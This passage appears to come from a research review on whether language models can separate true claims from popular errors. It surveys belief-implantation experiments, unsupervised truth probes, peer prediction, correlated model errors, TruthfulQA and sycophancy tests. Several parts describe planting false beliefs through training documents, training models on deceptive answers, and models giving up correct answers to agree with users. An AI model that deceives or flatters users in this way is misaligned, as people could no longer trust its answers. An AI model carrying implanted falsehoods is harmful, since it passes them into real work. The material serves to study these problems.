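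One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had learned this claim wrote the wrong temperature into oven software and used it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. On most claims, the models held their position through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. Telling them that their recent training had included something false, and to reason from first principles, lowered their belief in the claims only slightly.

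The researchers also put the false claims in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions for each. The model used these claims in its work too, but often abandoned them when challenged, and its internal representations still distinguished them from genuine knowledge. A network can thus act on claims in a prompt without changing what it represents as true, but repeated assertion in training can change that. For the Scientist AI, this means contextualization has to separate claims from facts during training.

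Claims that plainly contradicted basic science were harder to implant. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The model therefore treated the law as true or false depending on the form of the question.

These documents asserted their claims, so believing them was a reasonable response to the data. A label marking a claim as false should change that response, but some evidence suggests it may not change it enough. In a small additional experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned who a string stood for better from "is" than from "is not", but "is" gave no advantage on questions about the person's life, such as where they had lived.

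*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model on documents about many false facts, each beginning with the relevant fact inside a special tag. The aim is for the model to treat any new statement in the tag like a fact from its original training. It came close to models fine-tuned separately on each fact on some tests and fell short on others, but belief rose steadily with the number of facts in training. A model can therefore learn that a tag means something like "treat this as so" and apply that meaning to statements it has never seen, which factual syntax would also require. But the tag works just as well for false statements as for true ones, so it doesn't test whether a statement deserves belief.

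### Facts that no document states

The latent-truth proposals also require a network to work out facts that appear nowhere in its data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that fine-tuned models can do this. In one task, the training documents gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. No single document identified the city, but the distances together did. After training, the model could name the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the documents again or reasoning in writing. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that linked them and calculate its inverse.

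The model could thus state the hidden fact as well as use it to make better predictions. But all the clues were accurate. The distances to Paris did not come from people with motives or shared misconceptions, so the experiment tests whether a network can combine evidence but not whether it can discount bad evidence. A harder version would mix in distances from a source that always placed the city 200 kilometres east of its true location.

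*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines how a network might come to represent truth just by learning to predict text. It uses a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and artificial data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. A network can therefore predict the next statement better by working out whether the first is true. The network first memorised the facts and then developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones. It inferred this signal as a latent variable instead of relying on particular words that go with true or false statements. In this experiment, a statement counted as false if it contradicted what the network had memorised, so the same process could mark a correction as false if nearly all the training text repeats the error.

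A method from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, represents truth explicitly as variables in the model. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) attaches a hidden variable to each step of a model's written reasoning, equal to 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training uses the correct final answer but no labels for the steps.

Veracity Search labels each step of a solution as true or false, using a known correct answer. It looks for the combination of labels to which, together with that answer, a language model assigns the highest probability. For example, suppose a solution has 14 pens in three boxes of four, then subtracts two to get 12. The model should assign a higher probability to the correct answer, 10, if it is told that the first step is wrong. A ten-step solution has 1,024 possible combinations, so the method searches for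 probable ones instead of calculating the full posterior. These labels are then used to fine-tune a second model, which judges steps when the correct answer is unknown.

On logic puzzles, school mathematics and common-sense questions, Veracity Search identified wrong steps more accurately than prompting a model with examples, and the second model reached comparable accuracy without the answers. Its judgements also helped models correct their own reasoning. The method is close to meeting Requirement 4.6, that every asserted claim have a truth variable behind it. But the paper notes that performance can depend on the kinds of error, and that most of its tests used errors the researchers had inserted. The method also depends on the answer key. If the key contained a popular error, the search would tend to choose labels that made that error probable, and could mark a correct step as wrong.

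### Running the Scientist AI's own tests

*The* tests suggested in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* overlap with some of these experiments.

| Suggested test | Closest experiments | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of questions, one about a fact and one about a claim | Jhang compares learned and reported evidence; *Belief in the Machine* asks about facts and beliefs | Both questions about a claim the model met in training, labelled as a claim |
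| Paraphrase | Du and colleagues express one claim in 19 ways | Rewording only the question, with the evidence unchanged |
| Contradiction | Du and colleagues ask about both London and Paris | Whether probabilities for many related claims fit together |
| Explanations that use facts | *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* | Explanations of why a source made a claim |

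The paraphrase test is the least complete, because "the capital might be London" and "the capital is definitely London" express different degrees of certainty and should affect the answers differently. The changes of tone are closer to true paraphrases, and they did affect the answers. A model that said yes to both cities contradicted itself, but Du and colleagues' main measure leaves such cases out. It divides the number of times a model followed the claim by the number of times it followed either the claim or its own knowledge. If a model followed the claim 30 times, followed its own knowledge 50 times and contradicted itself 20 times, its score would be 30/80, or 37.5 per cent.

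Testing Assumption 4.11, that the trained Predictor won't rule out the intended meaning of a statement, requires an experiment that combines the labels, the hidden facts and the unreliable sources. Researchers could extend the unnamed-city experiment. Some records would give measured distances as facts, while many more would report where people said the city was, with most of them making the same mistake. After training, the model should answer correctly when asked where the city is, and give the mistaken answer when asked where most people said it was. Researchers could then remove the measurements a few at a time to see when the model starts giving the mistaken answer to the first question too.

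## Training on consistency and agreement instead of truth labels

The extended unnamed-city experiment would include some trusted measurements. Other methods are meant to find the truth without such measurements, using only how answers fit together. They might involve checking whether a statement and its negation get compatible probabilities, or whether an answer is more popular than people expected. Researchers first developed such methods for people's answers and later adapted the idea to language models.

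### When the majority is wrong

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident respondents didn't help, because both sides were about equally confident.

The researchers also asked everyone to predict how other people would vote, and chose the answer that got more votes than predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer. People who said "yes" expected nearly everybody to agree with them, while people who said "no" expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share of the vote, so the rule correctly chose "no".

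A simple model shows why this works. Suppose people start out thinking that Philadelphia is the capital with probability 7/12, and each then gets one piece of private evidence. If Philadelphia is the capital, the evidence leads 20 people in 21 to vote yes. If it isn't, the evidence still leads 2 in 3 to vote yes. Everyone knows these numbers, but not which case is real. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter becomes 2/3 sure that Philadelphia is the capital and predicts a yes vote of

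(2/3 × 20/21) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 6/7, or 86 per cent.

Someone who votes no becomes 5/6 sure that Philadelphia isn't the capital and predicts that 71 per cent of people will vote yes. Every prediction lies between the two possible results, 67 and 95 per cent. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual result is 67 per cent, so "yes" gets fewer votes than people predicted.

Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. They choose the model's numbers so that the votes and confidence levels are the same for both cities.

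| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

A method that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer for both cities, so it will get one of them wrong. The predictions supply the missing information because they show how people would expect to vote if the facts were different.

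The rule is closely related to the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Under the serum, people earn money for predicting the vote accurately. They also earn money for their own answer, according to the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, which is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. With many voters, "yes" earns −0.19 in the Philadelphia example and "no" earns 0.62. But a yes voter thinks Philadelphia is probably the capital, in which case "yes" would earn 0.11 and "no" −1.13. Her expected payment is about 0.01 for "yes" and −0.55 for "no", so she does better by giving the answer she believes, even though it is wrong.

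### Results and limits with people

The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 items on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote on the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence. It was most useful for state capitals, where it made 48 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote.

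The art prices show how the rule handles shared evidence. Most artworks are cheap, so it is reasonable to guess that an unfamiliar one is too. But a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, much as a model that assumes independence counts copied reports several times. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of correctly pricing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent.

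In theory, the rule assumes that people share the same prior and know how the vote would go in each case. Whoever runs the survey needs to know neither. Prelec and colleagues say some departures from these assumptions do little harm. For example, people who find the prediction too hard may guess an even split, which only moves the result towards the majority's answer. This may be why the rule made just 14 per cent fewer errors on the general knowledge questions, where most average predictions were between 40 and 60 per cent.

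The rule also works only if somebody has good evidence. In the brain example, where 70 people in 100 say yes, it would choose the correct "no" if people predicted 85 yes votes, but "yes" if they predicted 60. It probably wouldn't have helped with ulcers when almost every doctor blamed stress and expected other doctors to do the same. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer that best fits misleading evidence may be wrong. The rule would also be hard to apply to ordinary training text, because people who make a claim online rarely predict how many others will make it.

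### Probabilities that add up to one

A language model's activations may contain information about the truth that its answers don't reveal. A year before Burns's weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find this information without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe turns the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Before training the probe, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe doesn't simply detect the last word.

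The loss for each question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. Since 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to one, the second term penalises a probe that gives both answers a probability near 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
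| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ never changes either term, so the loss can't determine which answer is true, just as reports alone couldn't in the statistical models. Burns and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy of both readings on each test set and reported the higher one.

They also suggest using conjunctions to choose between the readings without labels. Suppose half of all statements are true and we join random pairs with "and". A quarter of the resulting statements will be true, but three quarters would count as true on the reversed reading. This could rule out a complete reversal, but not a coherent set of mistaken beliefs, because people who are wrong about the world still use "and" correctly.

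Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. In one test, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent search didn't fall.

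### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that these results don't come from any special property of knowledge. They prove that a probe can achieve zero loss with any division of questions into two groups. For example, it could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Each pair of probabilities adds up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero.

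Their second theorem applies to probes with imperfect losses and uses a slightly corrected version of the loss. The loss is an average over separate questions, so we can reverse the answer to any one of them without changing the loss. With 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers have the same loss. The statistical models had only two readings because their error rates applied to all claims at once.

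The theorems don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could represent every pattern, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many perfectly identified which word had been added.

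In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copied, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes mostly recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have represented her beliefs and could instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

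Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the test item. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and misclassifying every text about a company because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they classified other texts well. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods based on the main pattern in the activations were mostly accurate in this experiment.

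Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with more elaborate consistency tests. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be largely consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by adjusting the activations before the search. Canavan and colleagues tried this adjustment on some of their own tests and didn't think the results changed their conclusions.

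### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stricter form of consistency, which connects the answers to different questions. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

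where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and α is a weight. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the sum is −0.42. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the sum is −2.77. Without the second term, giving every example the same label could also score well. A simple rule, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right, prevents this.

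There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search continues. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

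The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on these labels with the alternatives.

| Task | Labels from the search | Correct labels | Human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
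| Identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

People who tried the blog task were right only 60 per cent of the time, so the method recovered an ability that their labels could not have taught. The result on misconceptions is also encouraging, since popular errors could have formed a coherent alternative to the truth. Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama's training data included the test questions, but they give reasons to think this doesn't explain their results. The third row differs because the "correct" choice there is the majority opinion of four people.

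Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model and then a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of a chatbot trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't directly measure how often the chatbots' answers were true.

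The method did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the pretrained model connected good poems with the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is already salient to the model.

The pretrained model also helps the method avoid swapping the two labels. The labels are the words "True" and "False", and the model has learned from text how people use them. It therefore gives "True" a higher probability than "False" for the claim "honesty is more harmless than lying", even if the reversed labels predict one another equally well. When Wen and colleagues started the search with only wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately.

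*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) measures coherence by how probable a set of answers is under a prior, and uses the pretrained model as that prior. It recommends pretrained models because, of the priors available in practice, they are closest to the distribution that generated the data. For a language model, that data is mostly human text. A coherent popular error may therefore also have a high prior probability, and the search for coherent answers has no other evidence with which to reject it.

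Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that uses less compute. It repeatedly relabels examples in light of the model's earlier labels, and its labels are about as accurate as the full method's. The political statements that misled most of their methods also misled this one. They tested it without fine-tuning, so the full method may do better.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

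Peer prediction, a family of methods that includes the Bayesian truth serum, rewards people for answers that help to predict what others say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to grade and train language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The second participant, called the source, earns

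log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The expert earns a logarithmic score for its own predictions.

Suppose participants are asked whether people use only a tenth of their brains, and the expert expects 70 per cent to say "yes". If one participant says "yes", the probability that another will too rises from 0.7 to 0.83. If one says "no", the probability that another will too rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The source then scores 0.17 for two matching "yes" answers, 0.69 for two matching "no" answers and −0.56 for a mismatch. A participant whose own answer is "no" has an expected score of 0.19 for saying "no" and −0.27 for saying "yes". One whose own answer is "yes" has an expected score of 0.04 for saying "yes" and −0.35 for saying "no".

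Each participant, even one that is wrong, therefore does best by reporting its own answer. Subtracting what the expert already expected reduces the reward for repeating a popular answer, but the calculation never uses any fact about the brain. If all the participants swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert knew it, every score would stay the same.

Qiu and colleagues state a theorem that if everyone shares the same prior, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant expects to gain by changing only its own strategy. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected reward. They also prove an approximate version for participants with different priors, if the groups of participants and experts are large and their priors come from the same population.

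In the training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In separate tests, such judges did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than 100-fold.

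A weak expert can thus help to correct a much stronger model, but the setting was favourable. The training answers came from four copies of Llama, and the researchers told only one to deceive, so the other three could support one another's honest answers. The theorems also cover one participant deceiving alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Models that have learned the same error will support one another's wrong answers even when they answer honestly and don't collude.

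### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share errors often enough for this to matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more in such cases. In one comparison, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, both missed about 22 per cent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to over 99 per cent of those.

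*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports how shared errors affect voting. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that no unsupervised way of combining the answers can recover it. But majority voting is only one such method, and people did better with the surprisingly popular rule than with majority voting. Testing that rule on these models would require them to predict one another's answers.

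Models can agree on a wrong answer even when they are highly confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, both with high confidence. The comparison covered only 46 questions, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Two models can give the same wrong answer without having learned it from the same source. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts for how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. If three wrong options are equally tempting, two models that err independently will choose the same one a third of the time. If one option attracts 80 per cent of wrong answers and the others 10 per cent each, they will match 66 per cent of the time. Whether matching errors come from a shared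 source or a tempting option matters for explaining them, but both make agreement weaker evidence of truth.

A simple calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with three wrong options. If their errors are independent and evenly spread, an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.98. Now suppose that both are wrong on 15 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 87 per cent of those cases. The probability falls to

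0.75 / (0.75 + 0.15 × 0.87) ≈ 0.85,

which is only slightly better than trusting one model.

### Adding a few trusted labels

Consistency can still reduce the number of labels we need. Suppose consistency tests across many questions leave only 1,000 plausible sets of answers, including the truth and the beliefs of various groups. If each trusted label ruled out half of the remaining sets, ten labels could identify one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Without labels, the choice depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations or on which set of answers has the highest probability under the pretrained model.

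Canavan and colleagues tried a version of this by training probes on the contrast-consistent loss together with labels for easy questions. They also combined many probes, in some cases giving more weight to those that did well on the easy questions. These methods sometimes beat the others, but none worked reliably across their tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use the methods on questions for which they had no correct answers.

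The trusted labels must also come from questions on which the remaining sets of answers differ. The true answers and the answers people would reach after a thorough investigation could both pass every test of consistency. Labels for questions that people can check correctly would not separate the two sets, because both give the same answers to those questions.

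## What models trained on human text say about common falsehoods

A perfect text predictor would repeat popular errors. Real language models only approximate one, and their developers adjust them further after pretraining, so we have to measure how often they repeat such errors.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is highly probable under the training text. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, which many people believe. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered that a human typically uses about 20 per cent of the brain. Other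 false answers don't come from imitating people. GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 (it is 152,643), an error that better training should fix. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to produce more imitative falsehoods, because larger models predict text better.

A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers 94 per cent of the time. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, reached 58 per cent. With the standard prompt, the larger versions of GPT-3 did worse than the smaller ones. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

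| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | True and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |
| 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 11% |

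An answer that asserts nothing false counts as true, even if it is "No comment". When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. At every model size, about a fifth of the informative answers were true, so most of the decline in the first column comes from larger models giving fewer evasive answers. UnifiedQA, with only 60 million parameters, scored 58.0 per cent, almost equal to the best GPT-3 score, but only 8 per cent of its answers were both true and informative.

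Evasion can't fully explain why larger models did worse. They also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities a model gives to prepared true and false answers, although no model did significantly better than guessing.

The choice of questions made the largest GPT-3 look worse. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on that model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on it. On these 380, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest.

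It is more certain that larger models did better on ordinary facts but not on misconceptions. Changing one to three words in each of a set of questions turned them into plain trivia, and the larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions made little difference. This is what we would expect if the models had learned the popular answers from text. The effect of the prompts also fits this explanation, since the same model was truthful between 12.5 and 58.1 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. A prompt changes what sort of writer the model predicts, much as knowing that a respondent is a neurologist would change the best forecast in the brain example.

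### Later scores

Four newer models soon wrote better answers. Gopher had been trained on more carefully filtered text, WebGPT could search the web, and OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. On the multiple-choice version, scores for Gopher, InstructGPT and Anthropic's model also began to rise with size again at the largest sizes.

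Without the extra training, Anthropic's model showed the same decline with size as GPT-3, so a fairly light change after pretraining was enough to reverse the trend. But scores improved only slowly with size. On a straight-line projection, an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48 per cent on multiple choice, compared with 95 per cent for a person, though Lin and colleagues expected faster improvement in practice.

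Progress did come faster. In Wen, Ankner and colleagues' 2025 experiments, Llama 3 scored 91 per cent on TruthfulQA when judging answers about misconceptions. This isn't comparable with GPT-3's 58 per cent, because judging a prepared answer is easier than writing one, but it leaves little room for improvement. Small differences between models near the top of the scale may reflect disputed answers. An outside checker disagreed with 7 per cent of a sample of the benchmark's reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

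High scores are also hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been public since 2021. Some of the reference answers cite Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, so the corrections were already on the web along with the errors. A model can learn both, and fine-tuning or a prompt can then lead it to answer like the people who write corrections.

### Giving way to the user

Models can assert falsehoods for reasons other than repeating what people write. In the September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio distinguishes imitation, which comes from pretraining, from flattery, which he attributes to training on human approval. He writes that text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true.

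Imitating popular belief and flattering the user should produce different patterns of error. A model that imitates popular belief will tend to say that people use only a tenth of their brains, regardless of who asks. A model that flatters will say so to a user who believes it and deny it to one who doesn't.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, measured how readily models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They tested compressed versions of eight small models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,500 trivia questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly when worded two different ways. The user then contradicted the model, asserted a particular wrong answer, insisted on it, and finally appealed to an authority, stopping as soon as the model accepted the wrong answer.

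| Model | Questions kept | Accepted the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 97 | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 313 | 95.8% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 97 | 89.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 241 | 82.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 287 | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 174 | 51.7% |

Two smaller DeepSeek models gave in more than 90 per cent of the time. In the Qwen family, larger models resisted more, including on the 78 questions that all three models had answered correctly.

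The models could usually still give the right answer. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters gave it in 89 per cent of cases when asked in a fresh conversation, but in only 8 per cent when asked again in the same one. The wording of the question also differed between these two tests. With the same wording, the model was right in 42 of 46 cases after a neutral exchange and in 16 of 46 after the full argument. By contrast, one of the smaller DeepSeek models accepted the user's answer for a single turn, then returned to the correct answer every time in the same conversation.

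This resembles a human simulator, since the model can produce the right answer but gives the one its user seems to believe. The wrong answers were merely plausible, so imitation of popular errors probably explains few of them. But some deference is reasonable when somebody insists and cites an authority, and the experiment doesn't show that approval training is the cause, because Dutta and colleagues did not compare the models with versions that had never had it. A pure text predictor might also give in, because people in written conversations sometimes do, and because a false sentence in the prompt makes a model more likely to repeat it, as Liu and Chu found. The controlled studies of RLHF are better evidence about the effects of approval training, though they measure misleading answers more broadly.

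### Models that have read only old text

Nearly every model in use was trained on text that contains both old errors and their corrections. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it learned from later text. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on historical documents.

The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). TypewriterLM has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913 (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, *A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs between 1913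 and 1946.

If models learn popular errors from text, models trained only on old text should make the errors of their period. The reported examples are suggestive at best. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Many people in 1930 might have said the same. Other odd answers don't reflect anyone's beliefs. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), a model trained on text up to 1875 explained "computer" as a "hypertrophied lung", apparently because it associated calculation with medical statistics and medical statistics with lung disease. A reader in 1875 could have said that a computer was a person who did calculations, though the paper calls the model's answer a logically constrained inference. A classical Chinese model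 described in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials writing about manufacturing quotas.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a measurement in *Chronologic*. They took questions and answers from books and other documents from 1831 to 1930, and checked whether a model gave the period's answer a higher probability than alternatives that were wrong or sounded too modern. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie chose the period's answer 44.0 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent for its "modern twin", a network of the same design trained on web text with the same amount of computation. The difference in training text is the likely cause of the gap.

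However, the gap could come from writing style as much as belief. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in 1800s prose, a modern Qwen model's score fell from 66 to 54 per cent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36 to 40. Many answers from the period are also still correct, so a model that chooses them isn't necessarily wrong.

A better test would use claims that most experts of the period got wrong despite published evidence for the right answer. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, citing matching coastlines and fossils, but most geologists still rejected the idea in 1930. A model that predicts the text of 1930 should therefore give it a low probability. If talkie gave it a much higher probability than the geologists' writings would suggest, that would be some evidence that it infers what is true from facts such as the matching fossils.

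Researchers would have to decide which version of talkie to test. Fine-tuning it for conversation lowered its score on the period's answers from 44.0 to 25.1 per cent, below that of its web-trained twin, but raised its score on Luo and colleagues' questions about historical events before the cutoff from 2.9 to 34.5 per cent. The first test compares the probabilities of fixed wordings, while the second requires the model to write an answer, which fine-tuning teaches it to do. Levine and colleagues also used a current Claude model to judge talkie's replies during fine-tuning, which they say inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by allowing only replies made up of words from a historical passage and a short list of common function words.

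### Discoveries and leaks

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Neither talkie's developers nor TypewriterLM's report anything like that. The closest result is that talkie, which was trained on almost no text about digital computers, can write a few simple Python programs after seeing examples. All the correct programs from such models were single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That takes some grasp of inverse operations, but it is far from discovering a fact about the world that nobody knew.

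Any more impressive result might be due to later text in the training data. One version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed, and the current version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to the developer's model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 model was trained on some text from after 1900.

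Luo and colleagues looked for such leaks by asking models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. Even on a lenient standard, at most 0.9 per cent of a model's answers about events after its cutoff showed real knowledge of them. The conversational talkie had the highest rate, but it met the same standard on only 53 per cent of earlier events, so its training text may well have covered more later events than its answers showed.

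They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a cataloguing problem. Libraries may date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of an old journal can pass a filter with a 1913 cutoff. This problem is especially serious for a test of scientific discovery, because scientists publish discoveries in journals.

### Recognising an answer

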